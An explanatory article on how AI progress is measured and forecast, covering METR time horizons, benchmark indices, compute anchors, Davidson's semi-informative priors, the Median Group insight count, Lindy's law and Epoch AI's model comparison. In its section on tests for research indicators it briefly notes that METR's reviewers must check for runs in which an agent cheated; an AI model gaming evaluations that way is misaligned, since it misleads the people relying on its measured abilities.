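# Discoveries, theory and new ideas as indicators of progress in AI research

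## What counts as progress in AI research and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) research aims to build machines that can do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as understanding language or writing software. Companies, governments and researchers try to predict how fast AI will advance. A *timeline forecast* is a set of probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level. Most extend a trend in test scores or computing power. A smaller body of work examines which theories, methods and discoveries appeared, how often they appeared, and how long they took to change what AI systems could do.

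A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks used to score and compare AI systems, such as FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. A *capability milestone* is a named task that AI either can or cannot yet do, such as beating the world chess champion, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. A *research indicator* is any sign of progress in AI research other than a benchmark score. It may be a new theory, a new method or a *discovery*, meaning an advance in public knowledge such as a proof, an algorithm or a newly found software flaw. *AI #196*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof did not count toward any benchmark score. It would also be a capability milestone if a forecaster had listed "AI proves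 the Riemann hypothesis" ten years earlier.

Three further terms describe where progress comes from. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. One example of a gain in efficiency comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. The hardware and the task stayed the same, so the gain came from better methods. An *insight* is a new idea that lets AI systems do more with the same resources.

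A *paradigm* is the broad approach that most of a field's work builds on. The current one is deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on data. *Recombination* means making something new by joining existing ideas. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributes much of the advance of early 2026 to recombination, specifically of language models with older symbolic tools, such as programs that execute and verify code.

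Many forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. But some writers use the term to mean AI that could replace most workers, or only most remote workers, and Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* drops it as too badly abused to be useful. Two forecasts of "AGI" can therefore differ by years even when the forecasters agree about how the technology will develop.

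### How forecasters build a timeline

Forecasts based on compute start with the human brain. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second, extended the historical growth of computer power, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. The "biological anchors" method, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra set out in 2020, uses several quantities from biology to estimate how much compute it would take to *train* a system as capable as a brain. The forecaster then estimates when a developer could afford each amount, given chip prices, budgets and gains in algorithmic efficiency. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives typical figures. A brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second and a person lives about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so a human's learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. Evolution could have used at most about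 10^45 FLOP to produce the brain. These two anchors differ by a factor of 10^21, so the predicted date depends heavily on which one the forecaster believes. Developers passed the lower anchor around 2023 without immediately reaching human-level AI.

Forecasts from benchmarks extend the trend in past scores. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times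 of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task, fits a curve relating success to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon does not mean the agent works for two hours or can do everything a person does in two hours.

The time horizon has grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May 2026, though METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. METR first put the doubling time at seven months, while *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) puts it at four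 months.

The slope of this line is more certain than its height. METR's own margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human working times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A steady doubling time does not mean that ability is rising steadily. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

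Other forecasters merge many benchmarks into one index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because some of the same models have scores on different benchmarks, a computer can fit all the values at once and place an easy test from 2019 on the same scale as a hard one from 2025. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that trend continues to October 2028, it corresponds to a time horizon of 17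 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR used Anthropic's version in November 2026 to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and credited most of the change to AI's help with research. A single number hides differences between tasks. In the data of Ho and colleagues, for example, Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

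Expert judgement is the oldest method and the least explicit. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who gave the field its name, overestimated progress, expecting a significant advance from ten people in two months, as Obsolete recounts. Later forecasters underestimated it. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their subfields had come in 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and put human-level AI a century or more away. Researchers who worry about AI risk have recently moved their forecasts earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, but says the consensus even in that community puts the most extreme risks a few years away. This group is small and closely connected, and well-informed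 members have failed to anticipate recent changes. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on thezvi.

### What scores and trend lines leave out

Benchmarks became the usual measure of AI progress because they are easy to run and their scores are easy to compare. But a benchmark *saturates* when the best systems get nearly everything right, and then it no longer shows which model is better. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that this limits forecasting, because nobody can predict the scores of much later systems on tests that have not yet been written. Scores on one test are also a poor guide to scores on another. In 2013 a forecaster could have extended the curve for speech recognition by two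 years, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Time horizons and merged indices reduce the problem but do not remove it, since both need tasks that the newest models fail. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set contained relatively few such tasks.

Test designers also favour work that a computer can mark. Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, involve no other agents and seldom penalise mistakes. AI developers can train their models most easily on the same kind of task, because reinforcement learning (training by reward) requires each attempt to be scored quickly. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up in other kinds of work.

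Evidence from less tidy work supports that caution. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Five months earlier, METR's benchmark had put the task length at which models succeed half the time at sixteen hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such gaps that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. The OpenAI and METR figures cover different work, so their ratio means little, and OpenAI's figure had doubled from 23% in March. The gap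 does show that forecasters cannot assume a benchmark time horizon will hold in a workplace.

A trend line shows that scores rose, but not why, or whether further gains will require a new idea. For example, Mowshowitz observes on thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so capabilities kept rising because a new method arrived in time. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, suspect that the important question is whether the recent acceleration is a new kind of progress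 or only the result of larger budgets, and they doubt that benchmark curves can settle it.

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, makes the most developed case against relying on extrapolated capabilities alone. Erdil accepts that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do passably, but tasks that AI cannot yet do at all have no trend to extend. Earlier predictions and descriptions of AI missed such abilities. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to take over work for which a programmer could write down the rules, but deep learning then produced systems that did not need such rules. Some economists later described AI as a technology for cheap prediction, shortly before it began to write essays and draw pictures. In 2016, the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of AI's important abilities that included neither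 programming nor mathematics. Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of tasks open to language models (20%) by the share worth automating (23%) and the cost saving (about 15%), and predicted that output would gain only 0.7% over ten years. The estimate is reasonable for AI slightly better than that of 2024, but it leaves out every ability that had not yet appeared.

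Erdil would use the human brain as evidence of what is possible. Developers can match a person at a cognitive task if they have the brain's running compute, a lifetime's training compute, a lifetime's data and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. By 2025 they had the first three for most tasks. Erdil assumes that the compute needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall in any power of ten between what developers have already used, perhaps 10^30 FLOP, and the 10^45 FLOP used by evolution. Their compute use should grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the fifteen powers of ten and gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

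The percentage deserves little weight, since the even spread over fifteen powers of ten reflects ignorance. Erdil also expected AI to become capable of scientific reasoning early, arguing that humans are not especially efficient at it, and the proofs of 2026 fit that expectation. The main uncertainty in the calculation is the search for better algorithms. Total compute is a poor measure of how far that search has progressed, which is why some forecasters use research indicators.

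### Five tests for a research indicator

Research indicators have weaknesses of their own, and a forecaster can put five tests to any of them.

The first criterion is whether an advance can be dated. The NanoGPT speedrun meets it well, with 82 documented improvements, each with a measured gain. Paradigm shifts are harder to date. Most histories start the deep-learning revolution around 2012, but Franco and colleagues divide the seventy years of AI history differently, so a rate of "paradigm shifts per decade" would depend on the historian.

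An indicator must also be chosen before the outcome is known. Someone who lists the breakthroughs behind today's chatbots will pick the ideas that worked, and Ng's table shows how different that list might have looked in 2016. The choice of a *reference class*, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely or how fast a new one is, can be biased in the same way. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 passes this test whether or not it comes true, because it has been in print since 1999.

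A good indicator also counts failures. The speedrun's list contains only successes, but two of its most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, according to The Decoder. METR also averages only the successful human attempts at its tasks, and when ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed ones, the time horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

To be useful for forecasting, an indicator should change before capabilities do. Perplexity did not do this between 2023 and late 2025, when it stayed nearly flat while OpenAI's models improved greatly. The share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone is a more promising candidate because faster research ought to produce better models some months later, though that link is still a hypothesis.

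Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other's time horizons, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and METR's reviewers have to check for runs in which an agent cheated. A machine-checked proof is much harder to game. Anthropic wrote its proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and later cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But a company can still choose which successes to announce, so even a verified proof doesn't show how many other problems the same model failed to solve.

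## Three forecasts built on past breakthroughs

To turn a list of past breakthroughs into a timeline forecast, a forecaster has to assume either how many breakthroughs are still missing or how long the wait for one usually lasts. Three models do this with explicit numbers. The Median Group, a small research organisation, counted insights. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counted the years in which AI research had failed to produce AGI. The blogger Scott Alexander counted the years since the last new paradigm. All three use the same equation, and two numbers in it account for most of the difference between a predicted wait of a few years and one of a thousand.

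### Counting insights

The Median Group published its model in 2018 and later revised it. The group listed insights, with details of who made each one. According to Epoch AI, an insight qualified if it was at least as significant as the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 neural network design that can retain information across a long sequence of words or sounds. The group then fitted a straight line to the number of insights since 1945.

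The slope of the line is the rate at which insights arrive. The model also depends on how many insights AGI requires in total, which nobody knows. Users of the interactive version could enter their own guess at the share already found or use a Pareto distribution, a probability curve with a very long tail. If researchers have found n₀ insights and AGI has not arrived, the Pareto distribution gives a probability of (n₀/n)^k that AGI requires more than n insights. With k = 1, there is a 50% chance that the total is more than double the present count and a 10% chance that it is more than ten times as large. A smaller k makes very large totals more likely.

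Suppose the line starts at zero in 1945 and a years have passed since then. The count of insights is now proportional to a, and after t more years it will be proportional to a + t. Putting these into the Pareto formula gives the chance that researchers will have found enough insights within t years:

P(within t years) = 1 − (a/(a + t))^k

The rate of discovery cancels out, so a historian who lists 500 insights gets the same forecast as one who lists 50, provided that both lists grow steadily from the same starting year. The list therefore supports only two features of the model, the starting year and the steady growth.

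Epoch AI's comparison, which used forecasts from 2022, summarised the model's output as a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. Setting a = 77 (the years from 1945 to 2022) and k = 0.25 roughly reproduces this, with 2% by 2030, 7% by 2050, 16% by 2100 and a median in the 3170s. These illustrative values are fitted to Epoch AI's summary and are not the Median Group's own parameters. The forecast depends heavily on k, and with k = 1 and the same a, the chance by 2100 would be 50%. The value of k can't be determined from a record of past insights, because k describes how many are still to come.

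### Treating each year as a trial

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which Open Philanthropy published in March 2021, presents a more elaborate model. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI research and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being developed by the end of 2036.

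The natural starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and initially assumes that every value of that probability is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AI, the 64 years to 2020 all count as failures, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036.

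Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rising to 99% if it lasts a month. Laplace's rule doesn't account for the common knowledge that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed right away.

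Davidson's model keeps the idea of repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success in the first year of serious effort, written as 1/N. The number of *virtual successes*, v, sets how quickly failures lower that estimate. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

1/(N + n/v)

For example, a forecaster might start with a chance of 1/100 a year and then see 50 years without success. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/150. With 0.1 virtual successes it would fall to 1/600, which Davidson considers an overreaction, and with ten it would fall only to 1/105, which is too small a change. Davidson prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. With exactly one, a first-trial probability of 1/N means a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 years.

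The *start date* determines which failures count. Davidson mainly uses 1956 but tries others, including 2000, roughly when a developer could first afford as much computing power as the brain has. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since then. If every year since then counted as a full trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 would drop from 4.2% to 0.2%. Davidson instead weights the years by how fast technology was advancing, so the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to about 140 trials and the chance is 3.1%.

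The fourth input is the definition of a trial, which may be a calendar year or a given increase in research effort or compute.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability has the largest effect on the result, and Davidson estimates it from four reference classes. The most relevant class is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Davidson lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, Davidson's conservative estimate for this class is 1/300 a year, while the optimistic estimate is 1/50. Notable mathematical conjectures provide the best data. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved each year, though Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

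The other two classes set upper limits. Only about two past developments transformed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests a chance below 1/130 a year. Davidson also checks whether the method would predict too many inventions at once. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* raised the same worry, saying the prior ought to work equally well for mind reading or greatly extended lifespans. Davidson supposes that scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive in a decade. These assumptions keep the first-trial probability below 1/100.

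Davidson chooses 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and calls all four arguments fairly weak. With calendar years as trials, the range gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036, and the central value gives 4.2%. The equation for the insight model gives the same central figure. With one virtual success, k is 1 and a is N − 1 plus the number of failed years, or 299 + 64 = 363. The chance of success within 16 years is then 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%. More generally, k is close to the number of virtual successes.

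Davidson's headline estimate is higher because it also gives weight to trials based on research effort (8% by 2036) and on compute (15%). The combined estimate, which gives some weight to AGI being impossible, is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Less favourable inputs give 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, while more favourable ones give 18% and 35%.

Three academic reviews accompanied the report. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected that a figure such as 7.3%, which appeared in the version they reviewed, looks far more precise than the judgements behind it. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern doubted that a single probability can express this kind of uncertainty, but considered the report the most serious attempt at the question so far. In his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), Robin Hanson objected to the shape of the curve, which makes AGI more likely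 to arrive in the first year of research than in any later one. If the true probability peaks some decades after research starts, the model will be least accurate in its early part. Davidson's main results lie there, since the 8% figure concerns the earliest dates and not the median.

Davidson's checks suggest that this error is moderate. One version of the model divides AGI into separate parts, all of which researchers must complete, so success in the first decades becomes very unlikely. If the chance of success in the first 100 years is held fixed, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

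A larger problem is that the model excludes all evidence about how close AI has come to AGI. With the same inputs and 70 failed years by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.6%. The model counts the six years after 2020 only as six more failures, regardless of what AI systems learned to do in that time. Davidson excluded such evidence deliberately and offered the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust. Davidson later built a different kind of model, which estimates how much compute AGI would require and how much sooner it would arrive with automated research, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

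### Lindy's law and the next paradigm

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander forecasts the next AI breakthrough using only the date of the last one. The essay replies to people who believe that large language models (LLMs) cannot become AGI and that the danger is therefore remote. It applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. No equally revolutionary paradigm has appeared in the nine years since, so Alexander expects the next one in about nine more. Alexander dates modern deep learning to about 2010, so the same rule gives about sixteen years for an advance of that size.

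Lindy's law follows the equation above with k = 1. With a = 9, the chance is 50% within nine years and 25% within three years, not four and a half. With a = 16, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI requires a new paradigm should give a 25% chance to that paradigm arriving within three to five years.

Lindy's law is closely connected to Davidson's model because it follows from Laplace's rule. A forum post, *An Attempted Derivation of the Lindy Effect*, works through the algebra using sunrises. After n sunrises, the probability of at least s more is (n + 1)/(n + s + 1), which is again the equation with k = 1. The post also finds that the average number of further sunrises is infinite because the distribution has such a long tail, which is why forecasters who use these curves give medians.

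"About as long again" is also ambiguous, because it could describe the average or the median time remaining. Cook explains in *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* that for a project whose duration follows a Pareto curve, the average time remaining is the time already spent divided by k − 1, so the two are equal when k is 2. Reading Lindy's law as a claim about the average therefore gives a 44% chance of a new paradigm within three years, while reading it as a claim about the median, as Alexander does, gives 25%.

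The models start from different years and wait for different events:

| Model | The wait ends with | a | k | Chance within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group (illustration, from 2022) | AGI | 77 | 0.25 | 3% | 1,155 years |
| Davidson, calendar years (from 2020) | AGI | 363 | 1 | 3% | 363 years |
| Alexander, since the transformer (from 2026) | a new paradigm | 9 | 1 | 53% | 9 years |
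| Alexander, since deep learning (from 2026) | a new paradigm | 16 | 1 | 38% | 16 years |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the second column. Alexander's figures are probabilities of a new paradigm, and converting them to probabilities of AGI requires assumptions about how long the paradigm needs to reach its full effect and whether it will be enough. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer. Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up and expects the next delay to be much shorter, since AI companies already own the necessary compute. If the delay is two years and the next paradigm has an even chance of leading to AGI, the 25% point for AGI comes after eleven years instead of three, ignoring any later paradigms.

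### Who chooses the breakthroughs

The Median Group drew up its list in hindsight and had to judge which insights were "as significant as the LSTM". Because the rate of discovery cancels out, a stricter or looser standard would change the forecast only if it made the line curve or changed its starting date. Some curving is likely because the importance of new ideas takes years to become clear. A list compiled in 2018 probably left out some insights from the preceding years, which would make progress look slower than it was.

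Alexander's forecast is much more sensitive to the choice, because it depends on a single item. The list in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* also includes the multi-layer perceptron (an early form of neural network, dated 1967), the training from human feedback that produced chatbots in 2022, and the step-by-step reasoning of 2024. A forecaster waiting for an advance as large as step-by-step reasoning would set *a* at 2 and give it a 25% chance of arriving within eight months. For an advance as large as the multi-layer perceptron, *a* would be 59, and the chance would take almost twenty years to reach 25%. The method does not settle how large an advance AGI requires, which is what people who expect a new paradigm disagree about.

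Lindy's law also ignores everything except the length of the wait so far. Davidson warns against this kind of reasoning with the example of a building that has stood for one month. Nobody should expect it to last only one more month, because most buildings last far longer. In the equation, prior knowledge of how long such waits tend to be raises the value of a. Alexander's list has seven years between deep learning and the transformer. Someone who in 2017 considered seven years the typical wait would now set a at 7 + 9 = 16, which lowers the chance of a new paradigm within three years from 25% to 16%. Davidson also considers half a virtual success (k = 0.5) plausible. With a = 9, that gives a 13% chance within three years and a median wait of 27 years. Alexander's 25% is therefore near the upper end of what this method supports, unless research is speeding up.

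Davidson's model uses reference classes instead of a list, and choosing them leaves just as much room for judgment. Davidson selected classes that yielded usable numbers, not necessarily the most relevant ones. Reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, most of which remain unfulfilled. The figure for mathematical conjectures is now out of date, because AI Impacts measured how quickly people solved them without much help from AI.

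### Whether more researchers make up for harder problems

All three models assume some kind of regularity over time. But easy ideas tend to come first, which should slow discovery down, while the number of people looking for ideas keeps growing. Davidson uses a standard economic model of research to work out the balance:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, ideas get harder to find. In many fields during the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. For the equation to fit this record, φ has to be less than 1. Solving it then gives

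A ∝ R^(1/(1 − φ))

where R is all the researcher-years that people have ever put into the field. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, the gain is about 2%.

Davidson therefore defines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years. A field whose workforce grows by a constant percentage has the same number of trials every year, so growth in the workforce offsets the rising difficulty. When the workforce stops growing, progress slows. AI has been growing faster than most fields. The number of published AI papers rose by 11.4% a year over two decades, while the effective number of researchers in the United States as a whole rose by 4.3% a year. At 11% growth, AI has about 2.5 times as many trials each year as a typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as 159 and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40, which raises the chance of AGI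 from 4% to 8%. The chance rises by less than a factor of 2.5 because the past failures also count for more.

Davidson's sources give growth rates for AI research from 3% to 21% a year, and the estimate for 2036 ranges from 3% to 11% depending on the rate used.

Alexander gives a similar answer in words. Fields gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the interval between advances about constant. Because AI research has grown unusually fast, Alexander regards the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait. Fast growth alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because a speed-up that applied equally to the past and the future would double both a and t, for example, and leave the ratio a/(a + t) unchanged. Only a further acceleration would shorten the wait. If the search for new paradigms runs twice as fast from now on, the next three years count as six and the chance rises from 25% to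 40%. Alexander expects such an acceleration once AI systems contribute to research themselves. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is evidence for this acceleration, although faster improvement within a paradigm need not mean faster discovery of the next one.

Epoch AI points out that the insight model's straight line is too optimistic if researchers have already found the easy insights, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. If the total number of insights grew with the square of time instead, the exponent in the illustration would double to 0.5 and the chance of AGI by 2100 would rise from 16% to 30%. If the total grew only with the square root of time, the chance would fall to 8%.

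Growth also affects the argument that the present is an ordinary moment in the wait for AGI, which is one way to justify Lindy's law. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observed that people interested in AI timelines are not spread evenly over that wait. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live within the last doubling. At 11% growth a year, a doubling takes less than seven years, so a randomly chosen member of the group should expect AGI very soon. But the same reasoning would have produced much the same forecast in any earlier decade with similar growth, and it uses no evidence about AI itself. It is only persuasive to someone willing to treat their own place in history as a random draw.

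### How Epoch AI compared the models

Epoch AI compared the insight model and Davidson's model with three others. One used the biological anchors method. Another estimated when engineers could simulate a whole human brain. The third drew on Robin Hanson's work on economic history and was based on how many times the economy doubles before it shifts to a much faster mode of growth. Staff members then weighted each model by how plausible they found its assumptions and method.

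| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Davidson | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Shifts in economic growth | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 |
| Median Group | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 0.03 |

Some of the staff gave the insight model no weight. The three models that rely mainly on historical frequencies give similar probabilities, 15% to 21% by 2100, but their agreement is weak confirmation. All three have long tails that leave a large probability for dates centuries away, and the equation shows that two of them are nearly the same model with different inputs.

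People who forecast by judgement expected AGI much sooner than the historical models did. Epoch AI's average of five such forecasts had a median of 2045, compared with 2089 for the weighted average of the models. One of the five was a survey of 738 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Its median was 2059, though only 17% of those invited had replied. Epoch AI suspects that most of these forecasters were extrapolating from recent progress in machine learning. Developments since 2022 favour those who did, and the historical models could not have registered these developments because they have no input for what AI can do.

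### Whether AGI needs a new paradigm

Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander begins by conceding that language models may never become AGI, and sorts the sceptics by how much of the current approach they would replace. He describes Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, as expecting the first AGI to come from deep learning but not from language models. On that view, the missing advance is about as large as the transformer. Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine ideas from deep learning with something else, which suggests an advance closer in size to deep learning itself. Alexander thinks AGI will almost certainly use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too.

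Marcus's position is hard to reconcile with counting the years since the last paradigm. Marcus attributes recent progress to a mix of language models and symbolic tools. If that mix is the combination AGI requires, the new paradigm has already begun and there is less left to wait for. If it is only a first step, nobody can yet say whether historians will count it as a paradigm.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten replied to Alexander with a more specific objection from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. A language model first learns by imitation, predicting what a person would write next. Developers then train it further and freeze its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before releasing it. A person, by contrast, keeps learning on the job for years. Byrnes argues that an imitation learner cannot become such a *continual learner*, because anything it picks up after release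 has to fit into the text it is currently processing and does not change its weights. Byrnes also believes, with less certainty, that developers cannot fix this by changing the later stages of training.

Some readers thought the argument too narrow, because developers already train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which goes beyond imitation and changes the weights. One reader suggested that companies could build continual learning but have little reason to, since they replace their models every few months and each customer would need a separate copy that started over with every new version. Another replied that a slow continual learner would be almost useless. A system that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a new employee picks up in five or ten.

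The exchange did not settle whether continual learning requires a new paradigm or only more engineering. Several readers pointed out that AI with fixed weights could still take over a large share of office work, so a forecast of economic disruption may not depend on a new paradigm, though a forecast of AI that masters any job the way a person does might.

Alexander's second reply does not rely on Lindy's law. New paradigms have tended to become useful when extra compute stopped improving the old one. Language models still improve with scale, so AI companies have little reason to gamble on alternatives. If scaling stalls, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while the companies test already published proposals, after which progress resumes from where it stopped. On this view, extrapolating the current trend gives the best forecast, even if language models themselves never reach AGI.

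This reply undercuts the first one. If companies have put off searching for a successor to the transformer, they have not spent the nine years since 2017 trying and failing to find one, so the length of the wait is poor evidence of how hard the next paradigm is to find. The reply also depends on a workable replacement being among the ideas already available. Alexander's own list has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. AI research had far less money and compute in those decades, so another gap that long is unlikely, but it shows that a field can go much longer than a few months between paradigms.

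A forecaster who knew what AGI still lacked could do better than any of these calculations. Davidson calculated how the forecast changes with the number of missing pieces, applying Laplace's rule to each piece and assuming 64 years of failure on every one. With one piece missing in 2020, the chance of completing AGI by 2036 was 20%. With two it was 4%, and with three it was 0.8%. The differences were proportionally smaller by 2120, when the chances were 61%, 37% and 22%. The calculation treats the pieces as independent, so the figures for two and three are too low if one discovery would supply several of them.

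## A map of the abilities AI still lacks

Davidson's calculation depends on how many pieces AGI still lacks, but it does not identify them. In *Artificial Canaries*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to do so in advance. They wanted a short list of *canaries*, advances that would warn of larger changes to come, named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They argued that surveys asking experts for a date do not explain why the experts disagree or what would change their minds, and that projects tracking AI progress gather many measures without working out which matter most.

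### From interviews to a graph

The method starts from a future event, such as human-level AI. Researchers interview experts from many disciplines about what limits current methods, asking each only about what they know well. A machine learning researcher describes the weaknesses of methods in daily use, while a psychologist names human abilities that machines lack. Each weakness then becomes a "milestone", meaning a broad ability rather than a single task.

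Next, the experts connect the abilities with arrows. At a minimum, an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The experts can also use it to mean that B is impossible without A. They settle disagreements by discussion and, if necessary, a vote.

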